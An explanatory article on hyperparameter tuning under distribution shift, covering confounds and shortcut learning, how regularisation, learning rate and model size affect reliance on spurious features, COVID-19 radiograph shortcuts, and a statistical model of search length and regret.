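# Hyperparameter optimisation when validation data do not match deployment

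## Tuning, validation data and deployment

In machine learning, hyperparameter optimisation, or tuning, means choosing the settings that training does not adjust. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), the weight decay (how strongly training penalises large weights) and the number of training steps. A complete set of hyperparameter values is called a configuration. Developers usually train a model with each of many configurations, score every model on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) and keep the configuration with the best score.

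Validation data normally come from the same collection as the training data, but the cases a model handles in deployment often do not. For example, a hospital may buy new scanners, or a model trained on last year's customers may be used for this year's. A configuration can then score best on the validation data and perform poorly in deployment. How often that happens and what a developer can do about it depend on how the validation and deployment cases differ and on what the tuned model is compared with.

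### The tuning loop

Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe a loop that underlies all search methods, simple or sophisticated. The search proposes a configuration, trains a model with it, scores the model on validation data, and stores the configuration and score in an archive. It repeats this until the budget runs out. In the simplest version, it then returns the configuration with the best score.

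Random search draws each hyperparameter's value independently from a range the developer sets beforehand, and ignores earlier results. It often beats a regular grid of the same size, because usually only a few hyperparameters matter much. For example, if only one of two hyperparameters matters, nine random trials test nine values of it, while a three-by-three grid tests only three.

Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to the archive. The surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the scores of untried configurations, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function combines each prediction and its uncertainty into a single number, and the optimiser trains the configuration with the highest number next.

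Tuning can make a large difference to performance. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues tuned seven settings of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to sort Amazon electronics reviews into positive and negative. The tuned classifier reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks that were then the state of the art. Tuning can also target a score other than accuracy, such as the Go program AlphaGo's win rate in self-play, which rose from 50% to 66.5%.

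Hyperparameters need to be tuned on data separate from the training set. Franceschi and colleagues point out what would happen if the search minimised the training objective over weights and hyperparameters together. In the logistic regression example, it would choose the weakest penalty on large weights that the range allows, whatever the data, because any penalty only adds to the training loss. Any reason to choose a stronger penalty has to come from the validation score, so the result depends heavily on where the validation data come from.

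### When validation loss can stand in for deployment loss

Let $\lambda$ be a configuration, $\Lambda$ the set of configurations open to the search, and $h_\lambda$ the model that training produces under $\lambda$. Let $V$ be the validation set and $\ell$ the loss on one example, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The search looks for

$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} L_{\text{val}}(\lambda), \qquad L_{\text{val}}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{(x,y) \in V} \ell(h_\lambda(x), y).$$

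The developer cares about a different quantity, the expected loss on the cases the model will meet in use:

$$L_{\text{dep}}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q}\,[\ell(h_\lambda(x), y)],$$

where $q$ is the deployment distribution. Experiments usually call it the target.

The first expression can stand in for the second if the validation examples are independent draws from $q$. The textbook treatment assumes this. Franceschi and colleagues assume that training examples, validation examples and future cases all come from a single task distribution $p$, and Bischl and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of supervised learning. In *HyperTime*, a paper on tuning for data that change over time, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) accept the objective as principled when there is no drift but call it "questionable" when there is.

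It helps to split the error in two. Let the source data be everything available during development, let $p$ be their distribution, and let $L_{\text{src}}(\lambda)$ be the expected loss over $p$. Then

$$L_{\text{dep}}(\lambda) - L_{\text{val}}(\lambda) = \big[L_{\text{src}}(\lambda) - L_{\text{val}}(\lambda)\big] + \big[L_{\text{dep}}(\lambda) - L_{\text{src}}(\lambda)\big].$$

The first bracketed term is sampling error. For a configuration fixed in advance, it averages to zero, and more validation examples shrink it, but a long search can select configurations that only fit this noise (overtuning). The second bracketed term is the effect of the shift, which extra source data will not shrink.

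A large gap between validation and deployment error does not by itself spoil the selection, because the search only needs to rank the configurations correctly. If a shift adds ten points of error to every configuration, the best one is still the best. The selection goes wrong when the shift raises the error of some configurations more than others, by enough to change which is best. Zhang and colleagues plotted validation loss against test loss for randomly drawn configurations on an electricity dataset, with validation and test data from different periods. The two losses rose together overall, but among the configurations close to the lowest validation loss, some with the same validation loss had very different test losses. This is a single scatter plot, but it is plausible that validation on mismatched data also rules out bad configurations and separates good ones poorly in other settings.

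### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and deployment distributions. The standard classification starts from the factorisation $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ describes how the label depends on the input.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the labels does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In a concept shift, the relationship itself changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of revised treatment protocols, after which patients with the same features have different outcomes than before. The same paper warns that a real shift can change both the inputs and their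 relationship to the labels, in which case a remedy for only one is not enough.

Concept shift is the harder of the two to notice, since the inputs may look much as they did before. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) give a clear example in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They trained models to convert the readings of a cheap roadside sensor into carbon monoxide levels, using data from before 1 December 2004, and tested them on the months after. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later points fell outside the earlier range, but winter weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed the carbon monoxide level that a given reading corresponded to.

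The mix of cases can also differ between source and target when both contain every kind of case. In one of the benchmark's splits, which uses simulated aircraft engines, the source holds all the engines from a set in which only the compressor wears out, plus a random fifth of the engines from a second set that adds fan faults. The target is the rest of the second set. Fan faults are therefore rare in the source and common in the target, and a plain average over the source gives them little weight. As Lawal and colleagues note, the model's inputs do not include the fault type, so this split is not a pure covariate shift either. The same sensor readings can go with a different remaining life once the mix has changed.

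Shift can also come from a new domain, where a domain is a part of the data with a common origin, such as one hospital, one camera or one year. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) uses PACS, an image collection whose four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A model trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth. The term "new domain" describes where a shift comes from but doesn't specify what changes. The inputs, their relation to the labels and the mix of cases may all change at once, and by very different amounts. With ordinary tuning, average accuracy in Zaveri's experiment was about 93% when photographs were the unseen domain and about 53% when sketches were.

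Extrapolation is a severe form of input change in which deployment inputs lie outside the range of the source data. Lawal and colleagues, for example, trained models on concrete no more than 28 days old and used them to predict the strength of older concrete. When source and deployment inputs overlap, a developer can in principle use the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ to give more weight to the source examples that resemble deployment. Under extrapolation, $p(x)$ is zero where the model has to work, so there are no source examples to reweight. The model's form determines what it predicts there. In a test on the heating needs of buildings, the training data stopped at a glazing level of 25%. At 40%, two tree-based methods still predicted the 22.8 kWh per square metre they had learned at 25%, but the true average was 25.4. Two configurations can make the same predictions on every source input and different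 ones outside the range, so validation scores from inside the range cannot show which to prefer.

### Confounds, shortcuts and groups

Some shifts harm a model's performance because of the features it has learned to rely on. A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the source data for reasons that may not hold in deployment, and a shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on a confound. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier. The car's body is a sound cue, but a highway in the background is a confound, because most photographed cars happen to be on roads. Nothing in ordinary training stops a model from using the road, and if roads and cars correlate strongly enough, the model will also score well on held-out images from the same collection.

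A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the confound. Here there are four groups: cars on highways, cars elsewhere, other objects on highways, and other objects elsewhere. A model that uses the road to predict the label does well on cars on highways and other objects elsewhere, but badly on the other two groups. If those two are small in the source data, the errors barely lower average accuracy, so many studies also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In deployment those two groups may be much more common, and the shortcut then causes many more errors.

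Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the spurious part still carries information about the label in training, and it carries none in deployment:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

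One illustration uses a relevant and an irrelevant feature, both correlated with the class in the training data. In the test data, the irrelevant feature's correlation is reversed. A model that separates the classes mainly by the relevant feature misclassifies two training points but no test points, while a model that uses the irrelevant feature classifies every training point correctly and every test point incorrectly. Validation data with the same correlation as the training data would tend to favour the second model.

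The experiment in the same paper shows a model relying on a shortcut. The model predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem, using numerical features of that problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values does not affect their behaviour, but it changes many of the features. A model using all the features had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to the features that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both. Because stretching does not change the right answers, the first model's drop must come from its reliance on something irrelevant to them. The stretching is artificial, though, and the result does not show how often real problems would expose the shortcut.

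### Three comparisons

Whether tuning on mismatched validation data helps or hurts depends on what the result is compared with. In a hypothetical example, the default configuration is 70% accurate in deployment, ordinary tuning selects one that is 74% accurate, a method designed for the shift selects one that is 73% accurate, and the best configuration tried is 79% accurate. Ordinary tuning is four points better than the default and one point better than the specialised method, but five points worse than the best configuration. Studies that make different comparisons can therefore seem to contradict each other.

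Only the comparison of tuned with default settings can show whether tuning did outright harm. Lawal and colleagues always included the default among the candidates, so the tuned configuration could not score worse than the default on the validation data. It beat the default in 59% of cases on fresh source data and in 49% under the benchmark's most severe shifts.

Shift-aware tuning differs from ordinary tuning in using validation data, or a score, designed to reflect an expected shift. Zhang and colleagues, for example, build validation sets from separate periods and consider the loss in the worst period as well as the average. Zaveri compares pooled validation, which scores on held-out examples from the training domains, with leave-one-domain-out validation, which holds out each source domain in turn, trains on the others and scores on the one held out. Comparisons like this must hold something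 equal, and the choice affects how the results can be interpreted. In Zaveri's first experiment both methods could try 100 configurations, but the domain-aware method trained three models for each one and the ordinary method trained one. In the later experiment both chose from the same 64 configurations, which separates the effect of the selection rule from chance differences in which configurations each search found.

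The last comparison is between the selected configuration and the best one in the pool. The difference in their deployment scores is the regret. Finding the best one takes labelled data from the target (choosing by such data is known as oracle selection), so regret is mostly something researchers compute in hindsight. Regret cannot be negative, and noise in the target scores tends to inflate the top score, so even a sound procedure can be expected to show some. For eight image tasks, Zaveri scored all 64 configurations on the target. The best configuration beat the median one by between 2.8 and 9.5 percentage points, depending on the task, while pooled validation left an average regret of 0.94 points. Regret is also the most that a better way of choosing from the same pool could gain, which in those tasks was 0.94 points on average.

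## How a search comes to select models that use a confound

When the validation data share a confound with the training data, configurations that rely on the confound get better scores, so regret can be far higher than in Zaveri's image tasks. A small example shows when this happens and how much higher the regret can be.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier must distinguish two equally common classes, and some feature of the input, such as the background of a photograph, is a confound. A case is agreeing if the confound points to the right label and conflicting if it points to the wrong one. In the source data, 95% of cases agree. In deployment, the confound carries no information about the label, so only 50% do. The search has trained configuration A, which relies heavily on the confound, and configuration B, which relies on it much less.

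| | Agreeing cases | Conflicting cases | Validation (95% agree) | Deployment (50% agree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 97% | 40% | 94.15% | 68.5% |
| Configuration B | 93% | 85% | 92.6% | 89% |
| Confound alone | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |

A's validation score is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 40 = 94.15, and the other scores come from the same weighted average. The search returns A, which scores 20.5 points lower than B in deployment. The last row is a rule that predicts the label from the confound alone. It scores higher than both models in validation but no better than chance in deployment.

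To generalise, let A be $a$ points better than B on agreeing cases and $b$ points worse on conflicting ones, and let $s$ be the share of cases that agree. Then

$$\text{acc}_A(s) - \text{acc}_B(s) = s\,a - (1-s)\,b = (a+b)\left(s - \frac{b}{a+b}\right).$$

A beats B when $s$ exceeds $b/(a+b)$. Here $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 45, so the threshold is 45/49, or 91.8%. The search picks the worse model when the validation share and the deployment share lie on opposite sides of that threshold. B is already the better model at a deployment share of 90%, well above 50%, though only by 0.9 points.

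The search can also make the opposite mistake. It would pick B if agreement in validation were 80%, but A would be the better choice if every deployment case then agreed. Wrongly picking B loses at most $a$, which is 4 points, whereas wrongly picking A can lose up to 45.

The same arithmetic applies to a search with many candidates. At 95% agreement, the agreeing cases have nineteen times the weight of the conflicting ones. A hyperparameter change that gains one point on agreeing cases therefore raises the validation score unless it loses nineteen or more points on conflicting cases.

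More validation data of the same kind would not help, and would make the search pick the wrong model more reliably. With 500 validation cases, noise would give B the higher score about one time in six, assuming that the two models' errors are independent within each kind of case. With 10,000 cases, that would almost never happen. Raising the share of conflicting cases above 8.2% would help.

The example assumes that each model is as accurate on each kind of case in deployment as in validation. Real shifts rarely meet that assumption exactly, but researchers have measured reversals like this one. In the work on predicting which of two optimisation algorithms will do better, Tanaka and colleagues also trained a model on features computed from the ranks of the values found instead of the values themselves. Stretching the scale doesn't change the ranks, and this model's $R^2$ was 0.66 on both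 the original and the stretched problems. The model with value-based features did better on the original problems and much worse on the stretched ones. Rank-based features came last on the original problems for every set of algorithms in the study. A developer who tuned the choice of features as a hyperparameter, using problems of the original kind, would therefore pick the value-based ones.

### Regularisation and model size

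A search can make this mistake only if its candidates differ in how much they rely on the confound and relying on it improves performance on the agreeing cases. Several ordinary hyperparameters affect how much a model relies on the confound.

The clearest theory concerns the ridge penalty, which is the linear-regression version of weight decay. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, split each input into a core part $x_c$, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part $x_s$, which only correlates with the core part. To measure how far a trained model $f$ relies on the spurious part, they swap in an unrelated core part $\tilde{x}_c$, leave $x_s$ as it was, and see whether the output still follows the original label $y$:

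$$C = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_c, x_s),\, y\big).$$

A model that ignores $x_s$ has $C = 0$. With no penalty and enough examples to determine the weights, $C$ is zero on average over the label noise. As the penalty rises from zero, $C$ increases, while the test loss on data with the same correlation falls at first. Bombari and Mondelli prove that $C$ is positive and still rising at the penalty with the lowest test loss, given enough examples per input dimension and core inputs that have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other. So a developer who tunes the penalty on validation data from the source selects a model that uses the spurious part, and a slightly weaker penalty would have made the model use it less. A very strong penalty pushes $C$ back towards zero, but only because it shrinks all the model's outputs, which raises the test loss.

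A penalty on squared weights favours spreading weight over correlated features. If two features are identical in the source data, a weight of 1 on one of them gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each gives the same predictions with a penalty of 0.5. The spread-out solution also varies less from one training sample to the next, and it is no less accurate as long as the features stay correlated.

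Model size can have the same effect. Bombari and Mondelli also study a random features model, a wide network in which only the last layer trains. Its predictions approach those of a linear regression with an additional ridge penalty, which stays positive even if the developer sets the explicit penalty to zero. A very wide model can therefore rely on the spurious part even when the developer applies no regularisation. In their experiments with a wide two-layer network, on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, $C$ stayed well above zero with almost no explicit penalty. However, the size of the additional penalty depends on the activation function, and it was too small to matter for one of the two they tried on the random features model.

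Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of increasing size on two image datasets. The CelebA models predicted whether a person is blond, which correlates with gender, and the Waterbirds models predicted whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, which correlates with the background. As the models grew, average error fell but error on the worst group rose. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training example had more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had 26.6% and the best large model had 42.4%. A search that scored these models by average accuracy would have picked a large one.

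Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. Their training objective gave the small groups extra weight, and a small model cannot memorise those examples, so it has to learn a rule that fits them as well as the majority. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the exceptions. In their simulations, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error once the groups that agreed and conflicted with the shortcut were equally large. The result depends on the extra weight. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size, so choosing a smaller network is not a remedy by itself.

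Their experiments also make regularisation look better than the ridge theory does. In the large models, a stronger penalty lowered worst-group error and raised average error. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports a more complicated pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to which the experimenters added a shortcut with a correlation of 0.95. They trained with seven strengths of weight decay for 200 epochs (passes through the training data):

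- From 0.001 to 0.01, the weights kept growing and the network went on using the shortcut.
- From 0.05 to 0.3, the weights grew and then shrank, and accuracy on clean images peaked at about 58%.
- From 0.5 to 1.0, the penalty held back learning altogether.

The three results can all be right. In a linear regression with plenty of data, training without a penalty already finds the core rule, so adding a penalty can only move the model away from it. A large neural network tends to learn the shortcut first, and penalising its weights may help it move away from the shortcut. A developer therefore cannot count on either increasing or decreasing weight decay to reduce reliance on a confound. Weight decay also needs some examples that conflict with the shortcut in order to help. At a fixed strength of 0.1, clean accuracy was 78.2% when the shortcut correlation was 0.5, and 10.2%, which is chance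 for ten classes, when the correlation was perfect.

### Training length and learning rate

The number of training steps matters because networks often learn the easier feature first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a small network and an artificial task. The label depends on whether two input bits are the same or different, and a third bit agrees with the label in most cases. A single bit is simpler to use than a comparison of two, and the weight on the third bit grows exponentially. Once the network classifies the cases where the third bit agrees with the label by a wide margin, they contribute little to further updates, so learning slows and the feature the network needs stays weak. After as many examples as would be enough to learn the task without the shortcut, accuracy tends to 100% on agreeing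 cases and 0% on conflicting ones.

The theorem covers only an extreme case, in which the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. When that share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule without forgetting the shortcut. Longer training could then improve the network while barely raising its validation score. In the worked example, a network that has learned only the confound already scores 95%, so a developer who stops when the validation score levels off may stop before the network has learned much else.

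Learning rate has a large effect on how much a network relies on a confound. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on image sets with confounds, such as digits whose colour correlates with their value. In most of the experiments, they kept the learning rate constant and trained until the network classified every training example correctly. They then tested the networks on data in which the confound no longer predicted the label, or on the group with the lowest accuracy. Across datasets and architectures, test accuracy rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. Raising the learning rate helped at least as much as varying batch size, momentum or the penalty on the weights.

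Their explanation begins with the same early phase, in which the network relies on the confound whatever the learning rate. A high rate makes the weights grow quickly, which makes the predictions more confident, including the wrong ones. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is large for confident errors. Suppose a network relies on the confound in every case, and the confound indicates the wrong class in 5% of them. If the gap between the network's scores for the two classes is 1, these conflicting cases produce about 18% of the total loss. If the gap is 5, they produce about 97%. The updates then come almost entirely from the conflicting cases, much as if someone had reweighted the data. With a low rate this effect stays weak, and the network can keep relying on the confound while it memorises the conflicting cases.

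Consistent with this account, the networks that did best on the unbiased tests were those in which conflicting examples made up most of the loss at some point. This is a correlation across training runs, and Barsbey and colleagues say they do not have a complete explanation.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, takes a different view of the learning rate. Following earlier work, it associates high rates with simple patterns that many examples share, and low rates with complex patterns and memorisation. This might suggest that high rates favour shortcuts, since a shortcut is usually simple and widely shared. But in both accounts, low rates encourage memorisation, and memorising the exceptions is what allows a network to keep a shortcut. The newer experiments by Barsbey and colleagues test the question directly, so they deserve more weight, at least for image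 classifiers like those tested.

For tuning, it matters whether confounded validation data would favour the low rates. The experiments with built-in confounds don't show this, because they report accuracy on unbiased data and on the worst group. On the ordinary versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, high rates also improved standard test accuracy. There $a$ is zero or negative, the high rates are more accurate on both kinds of case, and an ordinary search would find them. So a hyperparameter can strongly affect reliance on a confound without leading a search to choose the worse setting.

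The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, seems to matter less. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) planted a spurious pattern in as few as three training examples. All the networks learned the pattern to some extent. Those trained with Adam learned it slightly more than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, and limiting the size of the updates made little difference.

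Developers who adapt an existing network often choose which layers to retrain. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the layers responsible for shortcuts by training some blocks of a network on confounded images and the rest on clean ones. No single block accounted for the damage. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the confound, and later layers by losing features that would have worked on clean data. This pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that they advise against a general rule about which layers to treat, and the same caution seems right for most of the settings above.

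### Configurations that tie in validation

In the worked example, the wrong model has the higher validation score. The two models can also tie. If 91.8% of validation cases agreed with the confound, A and B would both score 92.3%, but their scores in deployment would still differ by 20.5 points. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls this problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data but behave very differently in deployment.

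In Zhang and colleagues' electricity data, configurations with similar validation loss had very different test loss. Barsbey and colleagues' learning-rate experiments show the same problem at the training stage. Most of the networks they compared had fitted their training data perfectly, so training accuracy could not distinguish those that used the confound from those that did not.

The problem is worst when the confound is perfect, because if every source case agrees, the validation score contains no information about conflicting cases. Two configurations that both score 97% might be 5% and 90% accurate on conflicting cases, which would make them 51% and 93.5% accurate in the deployment setting of the example. Which one the search returns then depends on noise in the scores, the order of the trials, or the kind of solution the training procedure tends to produce.

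A tie is in one way easier to deal with than a misleading score. To choose B over A in the original example, a developer needs a good reason to give up 1.55 points of validation accuracy. When configurations are tied, even weak evidence about deployment is enough to decide between them, because neither choice lowers validation accuracy.

### COVID-19 radiographs

Perfect confounding has occurred in published medical research. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources also separated positive images from negative ones.

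DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this design to see what such networks learn. Their first dataset combined negative images from a collection of 112,120 radiographs from one American hospital with positive images from an online repository of 408, gathered largely from figures in scientific publications. Their second dataset, meant to be fairer, combined negative images from a collection of 96,270 radiographs from a hospital in Valencia with positive images from a collection of 1,596 from the same regional hospital system.

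They trained a standard network for 30 epochs and kept the version from the epoch with the best validation score. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The validation images came from the same repositories as the training images, so the source of an image predicted its label perfectly in both. Choosing an epoch this way is a small hyperparameter search, and the validation score could not penalise a model for recognising the source instead of the disease.

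The networks did very well on held-out images from the first dataset but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Performance also dropped sharply when they were trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, although the second dataset's images all came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. Two simpler models generalised no better. They think this may be because, unlike Sagawa and colleagues, they did not reweight the training data. The gap also remained when they counted images from the second dataset as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in what the labels meant is unlikely to be the cause.

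The researchers also edited the images directly. Radiographs carry small markers that identify the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between sources. In one pair of images, swapping the markers raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million and cut them for the positive image by a factor of almost 300. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted odds. These tests were on individual images, but they leave little doubt that the networks used such cues.

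Splitting the source data differently would not have exposed the problem. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* that differences in how hospitals acquire their data are spread evenly over the training and test portions of a dataset, so cross-validation does not detect them either. On another collection of COVID-19 X-rays, their model had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out images and 0.64 on images from a different source. They then shuffled the pixels of every image, which destroys the anatomy and keeps only the overall distribution of brightness. A model trained on the shuffled images still reached an AUROC of 0.80. Across all their datasets, which included heart recordings and clinical notes, the average AUROC was 0.87 on source data and 0.68 on external data.

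Validating on images from another hospital revealed the problem in these studies, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it may not be enough, because an external dataset can share the shortcut. In both of their datasets, patient position differed between positive and negative images in similar ways. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If either correlates with COVID-19 status in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test. From this they conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That estimate is less certain than their other findings, because they showed that sex and X-ray direction could serve as shortcuts but did not measure how much their classifiers relied on them.

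The threshold from the worked example also applies to external data. If the confound agrees with the label in more than 91.8% of the external cases, a search that validates on those cases will still choose A.

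## What a longer search adds

The worked example compared two configurations, but a real search may compare hundreds. Each extra trial can raise the best validation score found so far but never lower it. Whether deployment performance also improves depends on how closely validation and deployment scores correlate across configurations.

### Noise and mismatch

A validation score can rank configurations wrongly because of noise, the sampling error from a limited number of validation examples. For a model that is 80% accurate, measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points on 500 examples and 0.6 on 5,000. The score can also rank configurations wrongly because of mismatch, the effect of the shift between validation and deployment data, which does not shrink with more source data.

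Work on noise in tuning usually starts from Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They split the expected squared error of a validation score into bias and variance. Bias is the score's average error over many possible validation sets, and variance is how much the score changes from one set to another. They argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias, because a bias shared by every configuration leaves the ranking unchanged, while noise can change it.

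However, a shift can make the bias differ greatly between configurations. In the worked example, validation accuracy was 25.65 points above deployment accuracy for configuration A and 3.6 points above it for configuration B. Reducing the variance would not correct their ranking.

### The expected gain from more trials

A simple model shows how the number of trials matters. Suppose a search draws $n$ configurations at random, and their validation and deployment scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the deployment scores, and let $m(n)$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal variables. The value of $m(n)$ is 1.54 for 10 trials, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

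A configuration whose validation score is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected deployment score $r\,s\,z$ above average. For the configuration with the best validation score, $z$ is $m(n)$ on average, so

$$\text{expected gain over the pool average} = r \, s \, m(n).$$

With $s$ at 2 percentage points, the gains in deployment are as follows.

| Correlation $r$ | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
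|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |

The sign of $r$ determines whether a longer search helps or harms on average. Either effect grows slowly, because each tenfold increase in trials adds less to $m(n)$ than the last. With a correlation of 0.4 and 100 trials, about one search in seven still ends with a configuration that is worse in deployment than the pool average.

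The top row also gives the expected score of the best configuration in the pool, since a search with perfect correlation would find it. The expected regret is therefore $(1-r)\,s\,m(n)$. With a correlation of 0.4, it rises from 3.0 points at 100 trials to 3.9 at 1,000, because the best configuration in the pool improves more than the selected one does.

The number of trials $n$ includes every option the developer compared, not just those in the automated search. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people often experiment by hand with data preparation, such as how to fill in missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. The true $n$ can then be much larger than the one they report.

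### How noise changes the correlation

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between deployment scores and the scores that configurations would get on unlimited source data. Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the standard deviation of those source scores, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each validation score. If the noise is independent of everything else,

$$r = \rho \, \frac{s_{\text{src}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{src}}^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

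The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so noise shrinks $r$ towards zero but cannot change its sign. The next table uses 100 trials, accuracies around 80%, and a standard deviation of 2 points for both source and deployment scores.

| Validation examples | Noise (points) | Gain if $\rho$ = 0.4 | Gain if $\rho$ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
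| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

More validation data helps when $\rho$ is positive. When $\rho$ is negative, a small validation set does less harm because the search chooses almost at random. The table somewhat overstates the effect of noise, because developers usually score every configuration on the same examples, and an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together without changing their order.

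Without a shift, $\rho$ is 1 and $r$ is positive, so in this model a longer search always helps on average.

### A good default raises the bar

The pool average is an easy standard to beat, because search ranges often include many poor settings. A default that somebody has already chosen with care may be well above it. If the default is $d$ points better in deployment than the pool average, tuning improves on it, on average, only when

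$$r > \frac{d}{s\,m(n)}.$$

If $s$ is 2 and the default is 2 points above the average, the correlation must exceed 0.40 for a search of 100 trials to beat the default, and 0.65 for a search of 10. If the default is 3 points above the average, the threshold for 100 trials rises to 0.60. Tuning can therefore do no better than the default settings even when validation scores are informative about deployment.

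Adding the default to the candidates does not remove this risk. The search returns the default only if it has the best validation score, and a configuration that beats it in validation may be worse in deployment.

### When the overall correlation misleads

The formula assumes that the correlation is the same throughout the pool. In practice it can be high over the whole pool but low, or even negative, among the top candidates, which are the only ones that matter for the final choice.

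Suppose half the configurations fail to train properly, for instance because the learning rate is too high, and score 20 points lower on average in both validation and deployment. Within each half, both scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of −0.3. The correlation over the whole pool is then 0.95, because most of the variation in both scores comes from the gap between working and failed configurations.

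With 100 trials, about 50 configurations work. The search picks one of these, so its choice is far better than the pool average. But it favours the working configurations that do worse in deployment, so its choice is on average about 1.3 points worse than a random working one. A developer who saw only the correlation of 0.95 would have no reason to suspect this.

This pattern was milder in Zhang and colleagues' electricity data. Where it holds, the early part of a search, which mostly rules out configurations that don't work, is safer than the later part, which chooses between configurations with similar scores.

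### Overtuning

Noise alone can make a search replace a configuration with a worse one. With 500 validation examples and no shift, the correlation in the model above is 0.75. If a late trial beats the best validation score so far by a third of a standard deviation, its configuration is worse than the one it replaces about 40% of the time. The average result still improves with more trials, because the gains in the other 60% of cases outweigh these losses.

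Cawley and Talbot found a case in which a longer search made even the average result worse. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known distribution and tuned a classifier on each one, adjusting its hyperparameters step by step to lower the validation error. On average, the validation error kept falling throughout, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the search began to fit peculiarities of the sample. The simple model doesn't account for this rise because its settings are drawn at random, not chosen by following the validation score.

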